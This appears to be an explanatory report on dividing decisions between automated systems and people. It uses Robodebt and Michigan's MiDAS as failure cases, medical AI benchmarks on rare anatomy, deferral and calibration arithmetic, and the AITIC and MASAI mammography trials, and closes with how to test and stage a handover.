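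Her case was non-routine only relative to the rule, because irregular earnings are common among people on benefits, as Murphy pointed out. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, gives another example on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. Students often have uneven earnings across a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year. The 2% in the agency example above would be much too low for a population like this.

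### Who reviewed Robodebt's debts

Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, with fairly harmless results. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the inquiry's overview, the department picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer then decided what the mismatch meant by reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asking the employer for details. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average was about right.

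Under Robodebt, the same mismatch became a debt unless the recipient disproved it. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In effect, the job of reviewing passed from trained officers with legal powers to the recipients themselves.

The recipients were badly placed to respond to the letters. The letters went to addresses on file, and since the debts could be five years old, many people had moved or no longer checked their government account. Those who did get a letter needed old payslips, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. The department had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. The online system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

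Even people who answered correctly could end up with a false debt. Some logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed them. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread the total over the whole period. The casual worker in the worked example would have been in this position if she had correctly confirmed that she earned A$26,000.

The department should have expected this, because only about 40% of the people it wrote to in its 2015 pilots had made contact, so averaging would probably be used to decide most of the other cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts that came from averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

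More independent reviewers did find the error. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to Murphy, about 29 decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal up to May 2017 rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt. The government did not change the scheme or appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. Each ruling concerned one person's debt, and the software kept applying the same rule to other people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, but officials left out the 2014 advice and first gave him new legal advice that supported averaging. When he pressed them, they handed over the older advice with an explanation that the inquiry found untrue.

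The government conceded a test case in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of that. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended a clear way for affected people to seek review, and a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. The last recommendation addresses the failure most directly, because the tribunal had already identified the fault.

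Centrelink also made a less crude version of the mistake than averaging income over a whole year. *The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes "income apportionment", which Centrelink used until 2020 when a payslip did not line up with a reporting fortnight. Staff or software had to guess how much of the pay belonged in each period, and the method credited people with earnings on days they had not worked. The ombudsman later found that this method was also unlawful.

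### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Unlike Robodebt, which mostly produced claims that people owed money, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) produced accusations of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced it around 2013 to find discrepancies in claimants' records, decide whether they amounted to fraud and collect the money.

When an employer's record didn't match a claim, the software flagged the discrepancy and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to respond, according to the ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a lawsuit by claimants. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. Failing to respond did too, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software then sent a notice and began collection, which could include taking tax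 refunds and part of the person's wages. Penalties were four times the amount at issue, the highest in the country, according to the trade magazine Government Technology, so a claimant whose honest mistake was treated as fraud could owe tens of thousands of dollars more.

Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire shows it. A claimant may have misunderstood a question on the form, or the employer may have made a mistake. A multiple-choice questionnaire gives the claimant little room to explain either possibility.

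The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016), is correct for the first group of cases that the state re-examined. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts: the state reviewed 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93.5%.

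Later groups of cases had lower reversal rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a further batch of about 28,000 cases, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) breaks down the final results by how the agency had originally decided the cases.

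| Fraud findings under review | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First group, reported in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final results: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results: referred by computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups in the final results have a combined reversal rate of about 70%. That is probably the fairest single figure for the whole period, though it excludes 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

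All of these percentages are shares of the fraud findings, so they don't measure how often MiDAS was wrong across all the claims it processed. They correspond to a positive predictive value of 7% for the first group and 15% for the computer's decisions in the final results. A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the reversals in the final review involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often flagged a real problem but mistaken it for fraud.

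In other cases, employers had reported wages for a quarter, and the agency later found that the claimants had not earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Robodebt had the same fault, except that the income figures covered a year.

### Why review did not stop the false fraud findings

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a person could carry out any stage of a MiDAS fraud case except generating the questionnaire. But no stage required a person, and the software could handle a case on its own from the flag to the collection of money.

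Investigators handled 22,589 of the cases in the final review, about 36%. The agency later reversed 44% of those findings, compared with 85% of the computer's. Investigators may have reduced errors, but the agency did not choose the cases for referral at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with. Even if investigators account for the whole difference, little more than half of the fraud findings they handled were upheld.

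The other safeguard was an appeal. At hearings, claimants often presented facts that these cases needed and the agency had never had. But only the 4,955 cases mentioned above, about 7% of the total, were resolved this way. The other findings stood until the state went back to check them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Records that Government Technology examined suggest that officials should have known more than a year earlier about a problem with the data, possibly caused when the agency moved records from a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

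Australia and Michigan both treated a failure to reply as if it were evidence. This can work in routine cases, where the record is right and the person has nothing to add. It works worst for people whose records are wrong, because they need to reply, and some of the circumstances that make a record wrong (several short jobs, a change of address, a defunct employer) also make it harder to reply. Anyone who relies on affected people to catch errors should therefore find out how often people reply when the system is wrong about them, because the overall response rate could be much higher.

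### Medical AI on rare and atypical cases

Robodebt and MiDAS failed because their software didn't have the relevant facts. In medicine, researchers can give a machine-learning system the necessary information and measure how much worse it does on unusual cases.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested 25 models that can read both images and text. The models answered questions about 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as an extra finger. Three medical students answered the same questions.

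| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Models, lowest to highest accuracy | 42.9–89.9% | 11.1–43.9% |
| Medical students, average | 91.2% | 83.0% |

On typical images, the best model scored within two points of the medical students' average. A hospital that tested the models only on ordinary patients might reasonably have judged the best one equal to a medical student. On rare anatomy, the students scored about 8 points lower, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which were among the best performers, scored between 26 and 41 points lower.

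Averaging over a realistic mix of patients would hide most of this gap. If 2% of images showed rare anatomy, a model with the top score in both columns would average 89.0% and the students 91.0%. The test is small, three students are too few to represent a profession, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. But repeated runs gave similar gaps, and medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, did only about as well on the rare images as a general-purpose model with the same architecture.

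Tests on written cases suggest the same pattern. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* gave four models patient information in stages, as a doctor would receive it. The models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, but were substantially worse and less consistent on a rare disease. Further information helped with the rare disease, but the models still had trouble combining and weighing the full evidence. Because the study tested only one disease of each kind, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from rarity. The rare disease affects several organ systems, which would make it harder to diagnose even if it were common.

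*When Cases Get Rare* drew its questions from published case reports in ten medical specialties. Several leading models struggled to give the expected answers from memory. The paper recommends retrieval, in which the software searches for relevant documents before answering.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that older decision-support tools built specifically for rare diseases were more accurate than large language models. *MedUPS* reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters (the fitted numbers that make up a model) outperformed the larger commercial systems in its tests after extra training on uncommon cases. This result needs more caution because other language models did the scoring and no independent clinicians checked the scores. Still, both papers suggest that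 the weakness on uncommon cases comes partly from what developers have chosen to build and train for, so developers could presumably reduce it.

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared models with physicians on 60 real clinical cases. The best models beat the physicians' average in more than 90% of the cases, and their advantage tended to be larger on the harder ones. This would be a reason to give non-routine cases to the machine first if they were simply the hard ones.

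But the study counted a case as hard when physicians and models both scored low on it, and the training data may still cover such cases well. A patient with four well-understood diseases and nine medicines is difficult for a doctor because there is so much to keep track of, and a model trained on a vast medical literature may cope better. The models often got images with an extra finger wrong, even though a person can easily count the fingers. The study's specialized models for traditional Chinese medicine also rarely beat even individual physicians, so only some models had the advantage.

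Whether a system or a professional does better on non-routine cases therefore depends on why the cases are non-routine. A hospital that wants to hand a task over to software has to measure both on its own unusual patients, and grouping the results by what makes the patients unusual would be more informative than a single figure. If the software's errors come mostly from rare diseases, a newer model may be enough to fix them. If they come from discharge letters it can't open, the hospital needs to give it access or send those patients to a doctor.

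## Dividing cases between the system and people

A system with authority over only some cases passes the others to a person, which is called deferral. The share of cases the system decides itself is its coverage. At 100% coverage, nobody sees a case before the decision takes effect.

### The deferral rule

The system should decide a case when the expected cost of its errors is below the expected cost of a person's errors plus the cost of the person's review:

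*system's chance of error × harm < person's chance of error × harm + cost of review*

Suppose the renewals clinic puts the harm of an average wrong decision at $400 and the cost of a doctor's review at $6. For one request, the software has a 10% chance of error and the doctor a 9% chance. The expected cost is 0.10 × $400 = $40 if the software decides, and 0.09 × $400 + $6 = $42 if the doctor does. The software should decide, even though it is slightly more likely to be wrong. For another request, the chance of error is 23% for the software and 12% for the doctor. The expected costs are $92 and $54, so the doctor should decide.

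At these prices, deferring to the doctor is worthwhile only if the software's error rate is more than 1.5 percentage points (6/400) higher than the doctor's. If an error does $40,000 of harm, as one with a blood thinner might, that margin shrinks to 0.015 points. The reviewer's wages therefore hardly matter in high-stakes decisions, and the choice depends almost entirely on who is less likely to be wrong. Delay can still matter a great deal, because the cost of review includes any harm to the patient while the request waits.

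Researchers use the same kind of rule to train software. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to an expert's wrong answer and adds 0.05 for every consultation, so a consultation counts one-twentieth as much as a wrong answer.

### Thresholds and coverage

Nobody knows the exact chance of error on a single request, so most systems rely on a confidence score. The software decides if the score is above a threshold and defers if it is below. To choose the threshold, the clinic can have the software and a doctor separately decide 1,000 past requests whose right answers it knows, and then sort the requests by the software's confidence. In the earlier example, the software alone made 50 errors and the doctor alone made 90. They might be spread like this:

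| Requests, by the software's confidence | Software's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 100 | 23 | 12 |
| Next 200 | 20 | 18 |
| Next 200 | 5 | 18 |
| Highest 500 | 2 | 42 |

The clinic can now work out what each threshold would cost.

| Requests deferred | Coverage | Software's error rate on requests it decides | Wrong decisions in total | Cost of errors and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
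| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 50 | $20,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% | 39 | $16,200 |
| 300 | 70% | 1.0% | 37 | $16,600 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.4% | 50 | $23,000 |
| 1,000 | 0% | – | 90 | $42,000 |

Plotting the third column against coverage gives the curve researchers use to judge such systems. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which concerns language models that make decisions, calls the error rate on answered cases the selective risk. Here the selective risk keeps falling as the software defers more, but the total number of wrong decisions falls and then rises again, because the doctor starts to receive requests that the software handles better than she does. A clinic that looked only at the software's error rate might choose 50% coverage. It would then pay for 500 reviews and end up with as many wrong decisions as if it had deferred nothing.

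Deferring 100 requests is cheapest when an error costs $400. If an error cost $4,000, deferring 300 would be cheaper.

A perfect confidence score would put all 50 of the software's errors at the bottom of the ranking, so the clinic could remove them all by deferring 5% of requests. The invented software still makes 27 errors after deferring 10%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from a perfect ranking the selective-classification gap. They trace it to cases that are inherently ambiguous, models too simple for the task, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small test samples, and practical problems such as data that change after training.

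The deferral rule also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that the software is right on 90% of the requests it scores at 90%. If it is right on only 80% of them, developers can relabel those scores as 80%. Relabeling makes it easier to set a sensible threshold but doesn't change the ranking, so at 90% coverage the doctor would still receive the same 100 requests. Rabanser and Papernot found that a common rescaling method, tested on a standard set of images, improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap more, because it changed which cases were rated doubtful.

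### Learning to defer

A threshold on the software's confidence accounts for the software's chance of error but not the doctor's. Some requests are hard for everybody. If the software has a 20% chance of error on a request and the doctor has a 25% chance, sending it to her makes an error more likely.

Learning to defer trains a system to account for the person's errors. Developers use past cases with both a known right answer and a person's decision, so the system can estimate whether it or the person is more likely to be right about a new case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this version of the problem in 2018. The same approach can choose among several people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* built three simulated experts with different strengths from human labels of photographs. Its method sent images to more accurate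 experts than random assignment did.

The training data are hard to get outside a laboratory. The clinic would need many requests that a doctor had decided without the software's help and that someone had later checked. It would also need new ones whenever its doctors changed.

### Confident errors

A threshold fails worst when the system makes a confident error on a case it does not detect as unusual. For example, the man whose hospital stopped his chlorthalidone has a fill record like those of hundreds of patients whose renewals are safe, so the software scores his request highly and renews it.

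Calibration does not prevent this. Suppose the benefit agency's system gives 1,000 cases a score of 99%, and 20 of them are non-routine. If it wrongly decides 0.5% of the routine cases and 25% of the non-routine ones, it makes about 10 errors. The score of 99% is therefore correct on average, even though one in four non-routine claimants gets a wrong decision.

Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the check can measure how far that list is from those of the training pictures. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares this distance with ordinary confidence as a way to decide when the classifier should abstain. A distance check can catch an X-ray of the wrong body part or a drug that was not in the training data. It would not catch the chlorthalidone request, because nothing in the data the software receives is unusual.

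Confidence scores become less useful when the data change, even if the change is visible. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on progressively corrupted images and on cancer slides from a different hospital system. As the data moved further from the training set, more of the errors were among the confident answers. *SHIFT-JEV* proposes a method for keeping the error rate under a fixed limit on the cases the system answers, even as conditions change. The method updates the model with batches of recent cases whose correct answers are known, so somebody still has to establish those answers.

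A more direct remedy is to check the output against information the model did not use. Jia and colleagues describe how this could work for COBIx, a tool that classifies bowel biopsies. Doctors take these biopsies during an endoscopy, while viewing the bowel through a camera. In the proposed workflow, COBIx would report a biopsy without a pathologist reading the slide only if it classified the tissue as normal with high confidence and the endoscopy had also looked normal.

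Other cases would never reach the model. A quality check would send blurred slides and tissue from outside the colon to a pathologist. Slides from transplant patients would also go to a pathologist, because these patients can have a disease that COBIx was not trained to detect. The clinic could similarly route requests using a single field in the patient's file. If it sent the doctor every request from a patient with a hospital stay in the past 90 days, she would get the chlorthalidone request, even though the software could not read the discharge letter.

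### Laboratory results that release themselves

Hospital laboratories have divided cases this way for decades, mostly with written rules. Under autoverification, software releases a blood result to the patient's record without a technologist looking at it if the result passes every check on a list. Typical checks are that the analyser reported no fault, that its latest quality-control samples gave the expected values, that the result lies within set limits, and that it has not changed too much since the patient's last test. The software holds any other result for a technologist.

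Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.1 millimoles per litre last week and is 6.8 today, where anything much above 5 is high. The patient may be in danger, or red blood cells may have burst in a badly handled sample and leaked their potassium. The software can hold the result without determining the cause, and the technologist then inspects the sample and may ask for a new one.

Autoverification can also release a wrong result without sending it for review. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's name on a tube and the potassium comes out at 4.3, the result falls within the limits, and the system releases it if there is no earlier result to compare it with. The laboratory can reduce this risk with better labelling, but tighter limits would do little.

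Autoverification is easier to defend than most handovers of decisions to software, for two reasons. Laboratory staff can read each check and test it with invented results. The released result also goes to a clinician who knows the patient and can ask for a repeat test if the result makes no sense, so the software's decision is final only within the laboratory.

### One-sided authority

An organisation can also give a system one-sided authority, which lets it issue only one kind of outcome, usually the favourable or harmless one, while a person decides whether to issue the other. Some laws on automated decisions, for example, allow software to approve a request but not to deny it. One-sided authority fits the deferral rule because one kind of error often does much more harm than the other. If a wrong approval costs $20 and a wrong refusal costs $2,000, the system can wrongly approve requests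 fairly often and still do little damage.

Since the mid-1990s, mortgage lenders in the United States have submitted applications to automated statistical systems run by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Broadly, the system estimates the risk of default from the applicant's credit history, debts, income and deposit, then either accepts the application or refers it to a human underwriter, who can still approve it. When the system accepts an application, the lender must still verify the information used, such as the applicant's income.

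The arrangement assumes that a wrong acceptance does little harm and that a referral is neutral, and both assumptions can fail. A household that gets a loan it cannot repay may lose its home. A referral means more paperwork and a longer wait, and a busy lender may drop the application, in which case the system has in effect refused it. The lender also learns more about wrong acceptances than wrong refusals, because it sees which borrowers default but never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

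When a patient asks for a prescription renewal, approval can be the dangerous outcome. A "favourable" decision therefore has to mean one that is harmless if wrong, rather than one the recipient welcomes. In breast screening, for example, almost every woman hopes to hear that her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is normal, but if a system wrongly clears it, a cancer goes untreated.

### AITIC: mammograms that no radiologist read

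In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, though fewer than 1% show cancer. Researchers have therefore looked for exams that nobody needs to read. A 2020 simulation by Dembrower and colleagues used the mammograms of 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, the simulation suggested that software could clear many exams alone without missing a cancer that radiologists would have found.

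The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested dividing cases between AI and radiologists, using exams from women who attended routine breast screening between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, gives the results for 31,301 women. The trial was paired, so the researchers applied two reading strategies to the same exams. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the AI strategy, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal and no radiologist read them, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

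OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind the percentages.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

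With the AI strategy, the number of readings fell by 63.6%, the detection rate rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), and the recall rate rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had decided in advance to count the strategy as noninferior, or acceptably close to standard reading, if it was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. It met that standard for detection but not for recalls, though Allegretto wrongly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it met both. The AI strategy found 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women for tests.

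The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Standard reading missed 54, and the AI strategy missed 24. Of those 24, 13 were in exams sent to radiologists, and the other 11 were among the 19,917 exams that the software cleared. That is about one known cancer in every 1,800 cleared exams, compared with about one in 47 among the exams sent to radiologists. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 cancers in cleared exams with the 54 that standard reading missed. Comparing all the cancers each strategy missed gives 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

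The AI strategy, however, both removed radiologists from low-risk exams and gave them AI support on the others. Clearing exams unread cannot find a cancer, so all the extra detections must have come from the exams that radiologists read. A programme could in principle keep that benefit and still have radiologists read the low-risk exams. Reading each of those exams twice would have added 39,834 readings to find up to 11 more cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with an average of 316 under standard reading. At a minute per reading, finding one more cancer would take about 60 hours of radiologists' time. Whoever sets the deferral rule has to decide whether to spend that time, which depends on what else those radiologists could do.

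The figure of 11 is also a minimum. Those cancers came to light only because radiologists were reading the same exams in parallel, and the count excludes cancers that both strategies missed. Such cancers are often found between screening rounds, when a woman notices symptoms. OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess these "interval cancers" for each strategy.

Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image. That is roughly one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, and radiologists may simply have been better at finding cancers the software missed on tomosynthesis. Still, a screening programme should probably set and test the threshold separately for each type of image.

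A missed cancer does less harm if it is small and the next exam is soon. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on a different study in which the cancers that AI missed were commonly smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The researchers concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk results without harming patients, but they were writing about annual screening. The women in Córdoba were screened every two years, which gives a missed tumour twice as long to grow.

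The researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts a workflow like the trial's, in a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. As of March 2026, Transpara had regulatory clearance only as an aid to physicians, according to ScreenPoint Medical.

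### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial also used AI to sort mammograms, but a radiologist still read every exam. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, exams the AI scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those it scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in the *Lancet*, reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Because the groups were separate and the researchers followed the women for two years, they could count the interval cancers in each group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 had a confidence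 interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set for noninferiority. This shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but the result is too imprecise to show that it was better. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading in the MASAI trial. That is close to the 50% maximum for a programme that starts with two readings per exam and keeps at least one. AITIC saved more only because most of its exams had no human reader.

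MASAI is therefore good evidence for replacing the second radiologist on most exams. It does not show what happens when software also replaces the first, because its system never had final decision authority. AITIC tested this, but without MASAI's follow-up. A trial that randomly assigned women to have their low-risk exams cleared by software without a radiologist reading them, and then counted interval cancers, would provide much better evidence than either study.

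### The cases left for people

Once a system handles the easy cases, people review a different mix of cases. In AITIC, radiologists using the AI strategy recalled about 15% of the women whose exams they read, compared with 4.8% under standard reading, and cancers were more than twice as common among those exams. AuntMinnie reported that an earlier simulation by members of the Córdoba group could not show how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of exams. AITIC offers some evidence, as recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points for ordinary mammograms and stayed about the same for tomosynthesis. The change in case mix may have made radiologists quicker to recall women, but the AI's marks on the images could have had the same effect.

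The system usually reduces people's time by a smaller percentage than their caseload, because it takes the cases they handle fastest, as Jia and colleagues point out. If a low-risk mammogram took 30 seconds to read and any other took 90, clearing AITIC's low-risk exams would cut the number of exams to read by 63.6% but reading time by only about 37%. Jia and colleagues also worry that clinicians who rarely see a normal case will lose their sense of how common normal cases are and start to over-diagnose.

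Deferral may send reviewers more cases from a rare class than they expect. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays classified by whether they showed a collapsed lung. The rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

In one experiment, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A system had deferred all the images, but the share of smooth galaxies varied between groups. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, and 62% when nine in ten were. In the groups with an uneven mix, people were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

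This differs from a better-known problem in airport and cancer screening, where people miss a target because it is rare. The participants were not professionals and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital. But the experiment casts doubt on the deferral rule's assumption that the doctor's error rates stay the same. The clinic measured them on an ordinary mix of requests, and they may change once she sees only what the software sends her. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. The clinic could also measure her error rates again on the deferred requests and adjust the threshold.

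The number of deferred cases can also change. If the benefit agency's system defers all non-routine cases and a recession raises their share from 2% to 10%, its caseworkers will receive 1,000 of every 10,000 cases instead of 200. The agency then has to hire more staff, let people wait, or lower the threshold so that the system decides more of the cases it handles worst. If it plans for none of these, the caseworkers will probably spend less time on each case.

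## How a handover is tested and staged

A deferral threshold depends on estimated error rates, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date once the system begins to decide. Organisations therefore tend to hand over authority in stages. They test the system on past cases, then run it alongside staff without using its outputs. Next, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, then after it takes effect, and finally people review only a random sample. At each stage, the people affected by the decisions bear more of the risk.

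### Past cases and silent running

A retrospective test gives the system cases that people have already decided and compares its answers with theirs. It can't harm anybody, and the testers can choose the mix of cases. A clinic that wants to know how its renewal software handles patients just out of hospital can pull 3,000 such cases from ten years of records instead of waiting for new ones.

The records contain whatever the staff decided at the time, including the renewals they approved in a hurry. Old files are also more complete than live ones. A blood result that arrived three days after the doctor's decision may sit in the file as though she had seen it, and software that uses it will perform better in the test than in live use.

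Sometimes the past cases used to test a system come from a different job than the one it will do. Doctronic, the company whose software renews prescriptions in the Utah pilot, supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%, according to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, but a renewal depends on what has happened to a patient over months. The Utah office considers a patient's history most important in long-term illness.

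In silent running, the system receives live cases and records what it would have decided, but nobody handling the cases sees its output. The clinic learns whether the data arrive on time, how many requests the system would defer, and where its decisions differ from the doctors' decisions. Automation bias can't inflate the agreement between them, because the doctors haven't seen what the system would have decided.

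A clinic learns little from silent running about the consequences of the system's own decisions. If the software would have renewed a drug but the doctor refused, the patient never takes it, and nobody finds out how it would have affected him. Silent running is also a poor fit for software that interviews patients, as Doctronic's does, because patients would have to answer questions for a decision that has no effect. Utah's agreement skips silent running and starts with review of decisions before they take effect.

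### Agreement is not correctness

In stages that include a human reviewer, organisations usually measure how often the reviewer agrees with the system. Agreement is easy to count but can be a poor guide to how often the system is right.

In the renewals clinic, the software alone gets 50 requests in 1,000 wrong and the doctor gets 90 wrong. Suppose the software and the doctor each decide every request without seeing the other's answer. There are only two possible answers, so they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

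| Software's 50 errors that the doctor also makes | Requests on which they differ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 86% |
| 25 | 90 | 91% |
| 50 | 40 | 96% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, and its agreement rate rises only because it makes more of the same mistakes as the doctor. Flawless software would agree with her 91% of the time, so a clinic that requires 95% agreement would reject it. Software that copied all her mistakes would score 100%.

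To measure a system's correctness, testers need an answer that depends on neither the system nor an ordinary reviewer. The best-known example of such a test is the pivotal trial (the main trial a regulator relies on) of IDx-DR, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a specialist interpreting the photographs first. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 based on this trial.

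The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Besides the photographs the software analysed, participants had wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the disease from these additional images without knowing the software's answer. Their grades, which served as the standard for judging the software, were based on better information than the software had and covered both the people it cleared and those it referred.

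IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with a usable reference grade, or 96.1%. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, against a goal of 85% set in advance, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a goal of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%, because only about 200 participants had the disease. Even a trial of 900 people therefore left some doubt about whether the true sensitivity met the goal.

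Prescription renewals have no reading centre. The nearest equivalent would be a panel of doctors who judge each request from the patient's full record and fresh blood tests, without seeing the software's answer. This would be slow and expensive, but a clinic could do it for a few hundred requests before the handover. The panel would find errors that a reviewer with the same fill record as the software would miss.

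### How many clean cases are enough

Even with a perfect standard, a short run without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

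| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no errors in 250 reviews rules out only error rates above 1.2%. At 10,000 renewals a month, a rate just below that would mean nearly 120 wrong decisions.

The bound also applies to the average error rate across whatever cases came in. If 2% of requests are non-routine, 250 requests include about five non-routine ones. Software that gets 20% of non-routine requests wrong has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To show an error rate below 0.1% on non-routine requests, the clinic would need 3,000 of them, which means waiting for about 150,000 requests in all. This is the main reason to test on archives, where testers can collect unusual cases deliberately.

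A good system can fail the test, too. Software with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If the clinic finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. Testers should set the number of cases and the permitted errors beforehand, or they may be tempted to keep testing until the figures look good.

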